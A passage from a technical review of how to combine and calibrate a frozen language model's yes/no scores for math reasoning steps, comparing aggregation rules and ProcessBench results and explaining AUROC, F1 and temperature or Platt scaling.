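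The minimum gives the right answer of 0.8 in both versions of this example. In general it is an upper limit, since a whole solution can't be more likely to be right than its least likely step.

### The length penalty

If a solution has twenty steps that each score 0.95, the product of the scores is 0.36. That low product is reasonable if 0.95 really is the chance that each step is right, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. In an exercise on this effect, Ought asks how anyone could become confident of an answer by checking many steps if each one lowers the product.

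The product rule can mislead when 0.95 is just the number a judge tends to give correct steps. Judge A in the earlier table of imaginary judges gave 0.95 to every right step and 0.85 to every wrong one. With these scores, a solution of five wrong steps would get 0.44, while a flawless solution of twenty steps would get only 0.36. The penalty for length also depends on formatting, since breaking the same text into more steps adds more factors below 1.

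Leaving out a step also raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. Without the division in step 3, the score of Ought's solution would rise from 0.18 to 0.36 if the other step scores stayed the same. Zheng (2026) works out in *StrictPRMBench* how such a deletion affects the score under each rule. The product rises whenever the deleted score is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score was below the old geometric mean, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. The last-step score changes only if the last step is deleted.

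In practice, removing a step also changes the other scores, because the judge is scoring a text with a gap in it and may mark down the steps that follow. Zheng therefore had seven trained scorers rescore solutions with a step removed, and checked whether the choice among 32 candidates changed. For every scorer on both benchmarks, it changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen scorer. On 397 grade-school problems, its choice changed 12 times under the product and 7 under the geometric mean, a difference that could be due to chance.

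Taking the minimum also penalizes longer solutions, but more mildly. Suppose a judge scores a correct step below 0.6 one time in twenty, independently of the other steps. A flawless five-step solution then has a 23% chance of a minimum below 0.6, and a flawless twenty-step solution has a 64% chance. Because the minimum depends on only one score, a single misreading by the judge can give a good solution a low score.

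### Finding the first error

The same scores can show where a solution probably goes wrong. For the first error to be at step $j$, every step before $j$ must be right and step $j$ must be wrong. With $s_t$ as the yes/no score of step $t$, the chances are

$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - s_j)\prod_{t<j} s_t, \qquad P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

These $T+1$ chances sum to 1 because each step only splits what is left of the total. Step 1 splits it into a wrong part, $1 - s_1$, and a right part, $s_1$. Step 2 splits the right part again, and so on until only the chance of no error is left. As with the product rule, each score must be the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right.

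Gadetsky and colleagues use the logarithm of this formula, which adds the log probability of a minus sign at step $j$ to the log probabilities of the plus signs before it. Their frozen judge picks the position with the highest total, counting "no error" as a position.

For Ought's solution, treating its scores as rescaled, the calculation is:

| First error | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
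| Step 2 | 0.76 × 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Step 3 | 0.76 × 0.57 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Step 4 | 0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.17 | 0.04 |
| No error | 0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 | 0.18 |

The rule picks step 2 as the first error, although the solution is correct. Step 3 has the lowest score, but it can be the first error only if steps 1 and 2 are both right, which has a probability of 0.43 according to these scores.

A simpler method is to flag the first step whose score falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ought's solution passes, since its lowest score is 0.51, at step 3. With 0.55 the method flags step 3, and with 0.6 it flags step 2. The cut-off usually comes from labelled solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares scorers, and for those that don't output a right-or-wrong prediction, it uses the cut-off with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

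The first-error rule needs no cut-off, but it is sensitive to the length of the solution. If every step scores 0.8, the chance of no error in $T$ steps is $0.8^T$, and the most likely position for a first error is step 1, with a chance of 0.2. "No error" is more likely than that for solutions of up to seven steps. At eight steps, its chance drops to 0.17 and the rule picks step 1, even though all steps score the same. Eight steps is close to the average of 7.56 that *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives for solutions in ProcessBench. If every step scores 0.95, the switch comes only after 58 steps.

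The rule can also be too lenient. With four steps at 0.8, "no error" has a probability of 0.41 and is selected because it is more likely than any single error position, even though the error positions together have a probability of 0.59. A program that only accepts or rejects solutions should base its decision on the probability of "no error", not on whether it is the most likely option.

### Which rules survive a correction of the scores

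A judge's scores are often too high or too low, and a common remedy is to correct each one. A monotone correction, which always keeps a higher score higher, doesn't change the order of the steps but can change the order of the solutions.

Suppose labelled examples show that steps scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 are right 85%, 75%, 65% and 40% of the time, respectively. Solutions X and Y each have two steps, scored 0.60 and 0.95 in X and 0.80 and 0.70 in Y.

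| Rule | X and Y before correction | X and Y after correction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.57 and 0.56 | 0.34 and 0.49 | Reversed |
| Mean | 0.78 and 0.75 | 0.63 and 0.70 | Reversed |
| Minimum | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.40 and 0.65 | Unchanged |
| Last step | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.85 and 0.65 | Unchanged |

The minimum and the last-step score each come from a single step. The correction preserves the order of step scores, so it also preserves the order of solutions under these two rules. The product and the mean combine several scores, so the ranking of solutions also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which the correction changes.

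Someone who ranks solutions by their lowest step score can therefore ignore calibration, as long as the same correction would apply to every step. Calibration still matters for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total, because the absolute size of the scores affects the totals whichever rule combines the step scores.

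A monotone correction can also change the first-error rule's verdict. Tripling the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, for example, keeps the judge's ranking of the four steps but pushes every score away from 0.5. Ought's scores become 0.97, 0.69, 0.52 and 0.99. The chance of no error rises to 0.35, above the 0.32 chance that the first error is at step 3 and the 0.30 chance that it is at step 2, so the rule now passes the solution.

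One more rule is a partial exception. The mean-logit rule, whose formula appears in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), averages the log odds of the step scores and turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{mean logit} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a yes/no score, the log odds are the difference between the two logits, so the rule averages those differences. A correction that multiplies every difference by the same positive number and adds a constant, as Platt scaling does, leaves the ranking unchanged, but other monotone corrections can change it.

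Like the mean, the mean-logit rule can give a solution a high score despite one bad step, and sometimes the score is even higher. Two steps at 0.999 and one at 0.01 have a mean of 0.67, but averaging their logits and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.96, because the large log odds of the two very confident "Yes" steps outweigh those of the clear "No".

### What tests of the rules have found

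Most direct comparisons use trained scorers, and the differences are often small. Gadetsky and colleagues compared the last-step and product rules for the model that they trained from a frozen judge's probabilities. The model chose among eight solutions to each problem. These are its average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|
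| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.1 |

The largest difference is one point, and repeated runs on a single benchmark often varied by that much. Gadetsky and colleagues chose the last-step rule for their other experiments, but these figures give little reason to prefer it.

Two rules can have similar accuracy but choose different solutions. With the Qwen scorer, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean each picked a solution with the right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems, but chose different solutions on 121 of them. On 500 harder problems, the product was right on 372 and the geometric mean on 369, and they chose different solutions on 216. Several of the 32 candidates usually reach the right answer, so final-answer accuracy is an imprecise way to compare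 rules when the quality of the reasoning matters.

The scorer's training data seems to matter more than the combining rule alone. Zhang and colleagues argue for taking the product or the minimum when scores estimate whether each step is correct, and for using the last step's score when scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Estimates of that chance overlap from step to step, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last one draws on the whole solution. Their own trained scorers fit this pattern. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also found that the last-step rule worked poorly for scorers trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on sampled outcomes.

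Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is one exception to this pattern. It learned from sampled outcomes, but in Zhang and colleagues' appendix it averages 64.1 with the last step, 64.2 with the product and 64.5 with the minimum. For four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the minimum and last-step rules gave the same score in more than 40% of solutions, because the lowest score fell on the final step.

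The best rule also depends on how the score is used. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that the product generally worked well for weighted voting, and the minimum for picking a single best solution. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for a trained scorer that reads images and found the geometric mean best or close to best, but it did not test the plain product or the minimum.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* uses judges that are closer to a frozen yes/no judge. They were not trained to mark steps, and their scores come from the logits of "1" and "0", rescaled in the usual way, but they write out their reasoning about each step before giving the verdict. The paper reports that the mean-logit rule worked better than the minimum for these judges, but it doesn't give the figures. For two trained PRMs, the minimum was clearly better. When choosing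 among eight solutions, the smaller PRM had an average accuracy of 45.8% with the minimum and 41.7% with the mean logit, and the larger one had 48.2% and 43.8%.

The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The PRMs' losses might come from very confident scores outweighing a low one, but that is a guess. The paper also prints the rule's formula without the logarithm, and as printed, the formula can never give a solution a score below 0.5.

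Zhang and colleagues also tested untrained judges, using only one rule. Each judge marked every step right or wrong, and the program chose the solution with the largest share of right steps, which is the mean rule applied to binary scores. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, this gave 65.5% accuracy, slightly below the 66.2% from a majority vote. The rule may partly explain this result, because it ranks a solution with one error in ten steps above a solution with one error in five, although both contain an error.

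None of these comparisons tested a frozen judge that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately. The minimum is a sensible starting point for choosing a single solution with such a judge, since it suits a question about correctness and doesn't depend on calibration. The product is better when the scores are close to the true conditional probabilities, because it also counts the smaller doubts that the minimum ignores.

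## How well does the score separate right steps from wrong ones?

In mathematics, a recent frozen model gives a right step a higher score than a wrong one about 94% of the time. Finding the first error in a whole solution is much harder, and two studies that tried it with frozen judges on the same benchmark got very different results. Hardly any evidence comes from outside mathematics.

### The benchmark both studies use

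ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics sets of increasing difficulty. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open Qwen and Llama models write the solutions. Human annotators then marked the position of the first error in each solution or labeled the solution as error-free.

| Set | Level | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions | Average steps, flawed and flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
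| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 5.3 and 5.1 |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 6.8 and 6.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 8.9 and 8.7 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 8.6 and 7.4 |

Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Flawed solutions still outnumber flawless ones by 2,221 to 1,179, because many solutions with right answers contain a false step. A judge checking a strong model's work would normally encounter far fewer errors.

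The labels stop at the first error in a solution, so any later steps are unlabelled. Agnihotri and Kapoor count 16,548 labelled steps out of roughly 25,700 in the benchmark. Each flawed solution has one step labelled wrong, and these make up about 13% of the labelled steps.

### Two frozen judges

Gadetsky and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the baseline for their own process reward model. They applied their first-error rule to Qwen's "+" and "−" probabilities. This requires no labels.

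Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3.8-27B. They asked a separate two-option multiple-choice question about each step and computed the score from the probabilities of the option letters. They asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. To turn scores into verdicts, they fitted a cut-off on 100 labelled solutions from one half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, then repeated this for 20 random splits. They used the same 100 solutions to fit a separate cut-off for a trained scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

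The table gives first-error F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. For the 14B judge, it also gives the two accuracies behind F1.

| Set | 14B: first errors found | 14B: flawless solutions passed | 14B: F1 | 27B: F1 | Trained 7B PRM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 75% | 49.8 | 72.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 33% | 61% | 42.8 | 72.1 | 77.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 46% | 29.4 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 44% | 26.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |

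The 14B judge does better than chance. An OlympiadBench solution has about nine steps, so there are about ten possible answers, and a random pick would be right a little over 10% of the time. But the judge is too unreliable to check olympiad mathematics, because it misses the first error in almost four out of five flawed OlympiadBench solutions and rejects more than half of the flawless ones.

These figures don't show whether the 14B judge ranks the steps badly. Gadetsky and colleagues report no AUROC, and the low F1 could come from scores that are too low for all steps, which would make the first-error rule reject flawless solutions and place errors too early in others.

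The frozen 27B judge averages 68.2, compared with 72.2 for the trained PRM. Most of the PRM's lead comes from the easier problems. It is ahead by 8.6 points on GSM8K and 5.2 on MATH, but by only 1.5 on OlympiadBench and 0.8 on Omni-MATH. The two are also close at ranking individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.940 for the frozen judge and 0.954 for the PRM. It is impressive that a frozen model nearly matches a scorer trained for the task, although the frozen model is almost four times as large and more recent.

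Agnihotri and Kapoor, who ran the comparison, work for FuturixAI, which built the trained readout their paper recommends and released it under an open licence. That readout averages 77.2 on the same test. The frozen judge is a baseline, so they had little incentive to search for its best prompt. They did give it the same labels and the same correction for option order, and their run of the PRM scored 73.0 against a published 73.5, which suggests that they set up that other baseline properly. If their affiliation affected the frozen judge's score, it probably lowered it.

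### Why the two results are so far apart

The average F1 is 37.2 in one study and 68.2 in the other. The study with the higher score used a better model, but the two studies also differ in almost every other respect, so the 31-point difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

| | Gadetsky and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Tokens behind the score | "+" and "−" | Letters of two options |
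| Layout | One conversation, with plus signs after earlier steps | Separate questions about each step |
| Option order | Not varied | Both orders, averaged |
| Choice of first error | Most likely position | Cut-off fitted on 100 labelled solutions |
| Average F1 | 37.2 | 68.2 |

Agnihotri and Kapoor also showed the 27B judge each complete solution and asked a single question, "which step is the first error?", with "none" as an option. This version used no labelled solutions, and its average F1 was 69.6, slightly higher than with separate questions and a fitted cut-off. F1 rose from 72.5 to 79.0 on GSM8K but fell from 63.7 to 61.0 on Omni-MATH. So the newer model doesn't need a fitted cut-off to do well, at least when it can see the whole solution.

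A cut-off might have helped the 14B judge a great deal. Testing this would require running both models with the same prompt and decision rule. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report an F1 for step-by-step questions without a fitted cut-off, which would be the closest match to the older study.

Other results also suggest that the model matters. When Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write a critique of each solution before naming the first error, average F1 was 32.6 for the 7B model and 61.2 for the 72B model, although the 32B model did slightly worse than the 14B one. The 14B model scored 52.2 with critiques, so it can find more errors than its immediate "+" and "−" probabilities reveal. The newer model may also have had the advantage of seeing ProcessBench's solutions, or even its labels, during training, because the benchmark has been public since December 2024 and the model was released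 in 2026.

Neither judge is close to the strongest models of late 2026. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact position of the first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions from GSM8K and MATH and judged 97 of 100 flawless ones correct, for an F1 of about 91. It was given a reference solution and the final answer, and the test used its stated verdicts instead of token probabilities, so the figure isn't a fair target for a yes/no score. The result does suggest that label errors are not what limits the frozen judges on the two easier sets.

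### Why a high AUROC can go with a modest F1

The 27B judge's AUROC of 0.940 is compatible with its less impressive F1 of 68.2. AUROC compares one right step with one wrong step. A checker must judge every step of a solution, and most steps are right, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, and a judge flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. Only 80 of the 170 flagged steps, or 47%, are actually wrong. If false flags at different steps are independent, a ten-step solution with no wrong steps has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of getting no flags.

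This judge's AUROC would be about 0.93 if the scores of right and wrong steps (or some rescaled version of them) followed two bell curves of equal width. The table uses the same assumption to show what happens when the user lowers the cut-off so that the judge flags fewer steps. It covers flawless solutions of ten steps and flawed solutions whose first error is at step 4. To locate that error, the judge has to pass three right steps and then flag the wrong one.

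| Right steps flagged | Wrong steps flagged | Alarms that are right | Flawless solutions passed | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 35% | 58% | 44 |
| 5% | 68% | 60% | 60% | 59% | 59 |
| 2% | 53% | 75% | 82% | 50% | 62 |
| 1% | 42% | 82% | 90% | 41% | 56 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because only the cut-off changes, not the scores. F1 varies by 18 points across the cut-offs and never gets much above 62. The best cut-off allows very few false alarms but misses almost half of the wrong steps.

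The actual averages in ProcessBench are about seven steps for a flawless solution and a first error near the fourth step. With those averages and an AUROC of 0.940, the same calculation gives a best F1 of about 67, very close to the 68.2 that Agnihotri and Kapoor measured. The match is partly luck, because real scores needn't follow bell curves and a judge's errors within one solution are probably related. But it means the modest F1 needs no special explanation, such as a badly chosen cut-off.

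The share of wrong steps matters as much as the cut-off. If only 2% of steps are wrong, and the judge flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones, only 14% of the steps it flags are wrong, although its AUROC is still 0.93. Precision is likely to fall in this way when a user moves a judge from a benchmark with many wrong steps to the output of a strong solver.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive a formula that makes the problem with AUROC more precise. They consider someone who can review only a fraction $m$ of the items and picks those with the lowest scores. Let $R(m)$ be the share of all errors that this review catches and $\pi$ the share of items that are wrong. Then

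$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

The left side is the share of errors caught, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100% of the steps. For the labelled steps of ProcessBench, with $\pi$ at 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.94, it is about 88%. This average gives a budget of 80% as much weight as a budget of 5%, though few people who use an automatic judge plan to review 80% of the steps by hand.

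In their experiments, they scored whole answers by the rescaled probability of "YES", but the formula also holds for steps. In one experiment, they compared this score with a signal from the model's internal activations and could not establish a difference in AUROC. Yet with a review budget of 5%, the other signal caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. For a similar reason, *How Language Models Fail* (2026), which predicts failures from token-level signals, measures the area under the precision-recall curve instead. That area depends on the share of alarms that are right, so it falls when errors are rare.

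An AUROC computed on steps pooled from many problems can also overstate how well a judge finds the wrong step in a single solution. ProcessBench mixes grade-school and olympiad problems, and first errors may be more common among the steps of the harder problems. A judge that gave lower scores to every step of a harder problem could then have an AUROC above 0.5 without detecting any mistakes. Neither study reports how well the judge ranks steps within a single solution.

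### A check without human labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested whether a flagged step damages a solution. They took 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to MATH problems that it usually gets wrong. The 27B judge flagged one step in each as the first error. They then had the small model complete each solution four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. If the flagged step is an error, the model should succeed less often when it starts after that step.

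| Flagged step | Success from before the step | Success from after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the frozen 27B judge | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Chosen at random | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Including the step the judge selected cut the success rate by about two fifths, while including a random step made no real difference. The random step controls for the chance that a long prefix alone makes the problem easier or harder to finish. So the judge finds harmful steps in solutions that no human has labelled, written by a model that did not contribute to ProcessBench.

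The test used the single question about the first error, so it is only indirect evidence about a judge that scores steps one at a time. It also measured the chance of success instead of correctness, so a valid step that leads the small model into a difficult calculation would look like an error.

Some of the flagged steps probably come after the real error, so including them changes little because the solution has already gone wrong. Results from the company's trained readout weakly support this, since restarts from before the steps it flagged succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the frozen judge. Because all 800 solutions had failed, the test can't measure how often the judge would wrongly flag a step in a good solution.

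### Harder problems

The 14B judge's F1 falls by almost half from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, and the 27B judge's falls by about an eighth. This is partly because the mathematics is harder and partly because solutions to harder problems are longer, which gives the judge more chances to flag a correct step as wrong.

The 14B judge passes 75% of the flawless GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If its mistakes were independent across steps, it would pass a right step about 94.5% of the time. At that rate, it would pass 61% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps, but it actually passes 46%. By this rough calculation, length accounts for about half of the decline from 75% to 46%, and something else about the harder problems accounts for the rest.

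Incorrect labels may explain part of the measured decline. Among the flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators agreed on the position of the error in 66.7% of cases on GSM8K but only 47.8% on Omni-MATH. The researchers warn that some labeled error positions may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. Even a perfect judge would lose points for each wrong label.

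A cut-off chosen on easy problems doesn't always work best on hard ones. For Skywork-PRM-7B, a trained scorer, Zheng and colleagues chose a cut-off on GSM8K and used it on every benchmark. Using the best cut-off for OlympiadBench would have raised F1 there from 22.9 to 27.1. That is still far below the scorer's 70.8 on GSM8K, so most of the decline had other causes.

The 27B judge looks much weaker on problems that the small Qwen3-1.7B model usually fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 MATH training problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most three times out of eight, and had the judge look for the first error in 4,451 of the small model's solutions. They scored each whole solution by the probability the judge gave to "no error". The AUROC was 0.698, so a correct solution scored below an incorrect one about three times in ten. For 14.4% of the failed solutions, the judge answered "no error".

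The 0.940 is for single steps and the 0.698 is for whole solutions, and the judge answered a different question in each case, so the gap should not be read as a drop caused by difficulty. The labels probably differ as well. If a solution counts as correct because its final answer matches the key, a judge is penalized for spotting a real flaw in the reasoning behind a right answer.

The wording of the question may matter a lot. The company's trained readout had an AUROC of 0.781 on these solutions when it had to locate the first error. During a later training run on the same problems, it had 0.89 when asked only whether the final answer was correct. The two sets of solutions were not identical, but the difference suggests that "no error anywhere" is a poor way to ask about a final answer. Even so, 0.698 is a reason for caution about using a frozen judge on problems at the edge of a solver's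 ability, where checking would be most useful.

Language models can misjudge steps that follow an unfamiliar method, even when the mathematics is easy. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests them as step checkers on linear equations, where a program can determine which steps are valid. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones, especially when they had to locate the first invalid step. ProcessBench can't isolate this effect, because it doesn't separate standard solutions from unusual ones.

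### Outside mathematics

*PRMBench* is also a mathematics benchmark, although its many error types may make it look broader. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) notes that PRMBench's creators built it from PRM800K, which consists of solutions to MATH problems. For other subjects, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several step-level benchmarks for problems with images and one, WebRewardBench, for programs that navigate web pages. There are no results on these benchmarks for the token probabilities of a frozen judge.

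*AgentProcessBench* (2026) comes fairly close to testing how well the score separates right steps from wrong ones. It compares the verdicts of 20 models with human labels for the steps of agents that use software tools, and the models include small open ones whose token probabilities anyone could read. But it measures only how often model and human agree on a step and how accurately the models find the first wrong step. Both measures use the model's stated label, so neither shows how well a continuous score would rank the steps.

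The most direct evidence, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), is discouraging. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, they had three open models each judge the steps of its own solutions, and used the probability of the label "true" as the score. On one of their datasets, MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the AUROC was 0.51 or 0.52 for every model, about the same as guessing. It was no better when they counted only the first wrong step of each flawed solution, so hard-to-judge steps after the first error don't explain the low AUROC.

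The subject matter doesn't seem to be the cause, because the scores did just as badly on mathematics. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.53 on GSM8K and MATH, compared with 0.940 for the 27B judge on ProcessBench. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap. In the study with the low scores, the models judged their own work, and two of the three were reasoning models, which normally begin a reply by thinking. The steps were short entries in a data structure instead of sentences, and GPT-4o, rather than a human, decided which steps were right.

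The paper's other figures suggest that nearly every step scored close to zero, which would be a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues discarded the 20% of steps with the lowest scores and measured the share of the remaining steps that were right. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, this share was within 2.3 percentage points of the score's expected calibration error. For Phi-4-reasoning on GSM8K, for example, the share was 69.3% and the error was 68.5%. If nearly every score were close to zero, the gap between score and accuracy would be about equal to the accuracy over all steps. The share of right steps left after discarding would also be about equal to that accuracy if the score were uninformative.

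The low scores have two possible explanations. The models may have favoured "false" for almost every step, which would mean they failed to recognise the right ones. Or "true" may have been an unlikely first word of the reply, so its raw probability would be low for any step. The second explanation is plausible because the paper describes the score as the probability of "true" and doesn't mention rescaling it against "false". Reporting the combined probability of the two labels would have shown which explanation is correct.

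There is somewhat more evidence on scoring whole answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor scored 5,120 answers by older models, divided equally among mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science, code and following instructions. Across all five categories, the frozen 27B judge had an AUROC of 0.709, well above guessing. But a judge of whole answers can sometimes identify a wrong result without finding the step that caused it, so this AUROC is a poor guide to how well the same model would score single steps in those categories.

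## Does a score of 0.8 mean that 80% of such steps are right?

It usually doesn't, unless someone has first corrected the scores using labelled examples. In the most direct test, a frozen judge's step scores differed from the observed accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. A correction fitted on 100 labelled solutions cut the gap to 1.5 points. But the correction depends on the problems and on how often the solver makes mistakes, and it can make the scores worse when either changes.

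### Why tuning makes probabilities extreme

The best early evidence is encouraging, but it concerns whole answers rather than single reasoning steps. Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and paired each question once with the right answer and once with a random wrong one. They asked pretrained models, which had been trained only to predict text, whether each proposed answer was true. The largest model's probabilities matched how often the answers were true well, except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

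When the same models judged their own answers without worked examples, the probability of "True" was usually near 50%, whether or not the answer was right. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write replies that people prefer. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated on three evaluations. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on all three.

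For a yes/no score, this means dividing the difference between the two logits by the temperature $T$:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_Y - z_N)/T}}$$

A score of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6. Dividing that difference by 2.5 gives 1.84, which corresponds to a score of 0.86. The same correction changes 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.01 to 0.14, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The program should still read the probabilities at a temperature of 1 and apply the correction afterwards.

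Tuning sharpens probabilities because its objective differs from that of pretraining. Suppose a model can't tell many questions apart, and "Yes" is the right answer to 70% of them. Its pretraining loss is lowest when it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning rewards only the reply. If a right reply gets one point and a wrong one gets none, a model that says "Yes" 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, and a model that always says "Yes" averages 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

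Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which stops this process partway. Let $q$ be the original, well-calibrated probability of "Yes" and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. With one point for a right reply, the best trade-off gives the tuned model these log odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1/3, original probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.62, 0.89 and 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 then turns them into 0.55, 0.69 and 0.86, close to where they started. One temperature can do this because the added term is almost proportional to the original log odds, except near 0 and 1. I chose the penalty to fit

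 this temperature, and real human feedback rewards much besides right answers, so the calculation only illustrates why a single temperature can work. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can repair.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Anyone who wants to read a yes/no score as a probability will therefore normally have to measure its calibration first.

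### Step scores on ProcessBench

Agnihotri and Kapoor made that measurement for the frozen 27B judge on the 16,548 labelled steps of ProcessBench. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated result for a judge that scores every step 0.87, the overall share of right steps.

| Step scores | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen 27B judge, uncorrected | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
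| Frozen 27B judge, corrected on 100 solutions | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Trained 7B PRM, corrected on 100 solutions | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| 0.87 for every step | 0.500 | 0.116 | 0 |

The uncorrected judge has a slightly worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.87, although it ranks steps very well and the constant can't rank them at all. After correction, the judge's Brier score is half that of the constant and close to that of the trained PRM. Its probabilities therefore seemed poor mostly because they were on the wrong scale.

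Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report whether the uncorrected scores were too high or too low, but at least 0.077 of the 0.211 ECE must come from scores that are too low. Only 13.4% of the labelled steps are wrong, so scores that are too high can add at most 0.134, and only if every wrong step scores 1. In that case no right step could score above a wrong one, and the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.5. Since the AUROC is above 0.5, scores that are too low must account for more than 0.077.

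So this judge scores many correct steps too low. The scores in Ought's cookie problem also look low, at 0.51 to 0.83 for four correct steps, but one problem is weak evidence. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a way to correct language models' ratings of reasoning steps, reports a related error on PRM800K. Its uncorrected rater marked computations and late steps wrong too often, including some correct arithmetic. Those ratings are right-or-wrong marks rather than token probabilities, but the error is in the same direction.

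Scores that are too low cause the largest errors when a program multiplies them. Suppose each step of a ten-step solution has a 95% chance of being right, but the judge gives each one 0.75. The product should be 0.60, but it is 0.06. Low scores also cause correct steps to be flagged as wrong at a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

ProcessBench doesn't label steps after the first error, so a score calibrated on its labels estimates the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right. The product rule and the first-error rule both require this conditional probability.

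The corrected ECE of 0.015 is an average over problems from grade school to olympiad level. A judge could score steps too low on the easy problems and too high on the hard ones, and the two errors could cancel within each bin. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report step-level ECE separately for the four problem sets. Separate figures would be useful given the pattern in *LUCID*, because a correction that treats all steps alike can't fix a judge that scores only computations too low.

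Calibration might also change as a solution gets longer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that ECE rises steadily with step depth, but it takes confidence from the probabilities of the solution's own tokens and compares it with whether the final answer is right. Without step labels, it can't show whether correctness scores are less well calibrated for later steps.

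### Fitting a correction

A temperature can't repair a judge that gives many right steps a score near 0.5, because it leaves 0.5 where it is. Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a(z_Y - z_N) + b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the corrected score. The slope $a$ stretches or shrinks the difference between the logits, and $b$ raises or lowers all the scores together. Temperature scaling is the special case where $b$ is 0 and $a$ is $1/T$.

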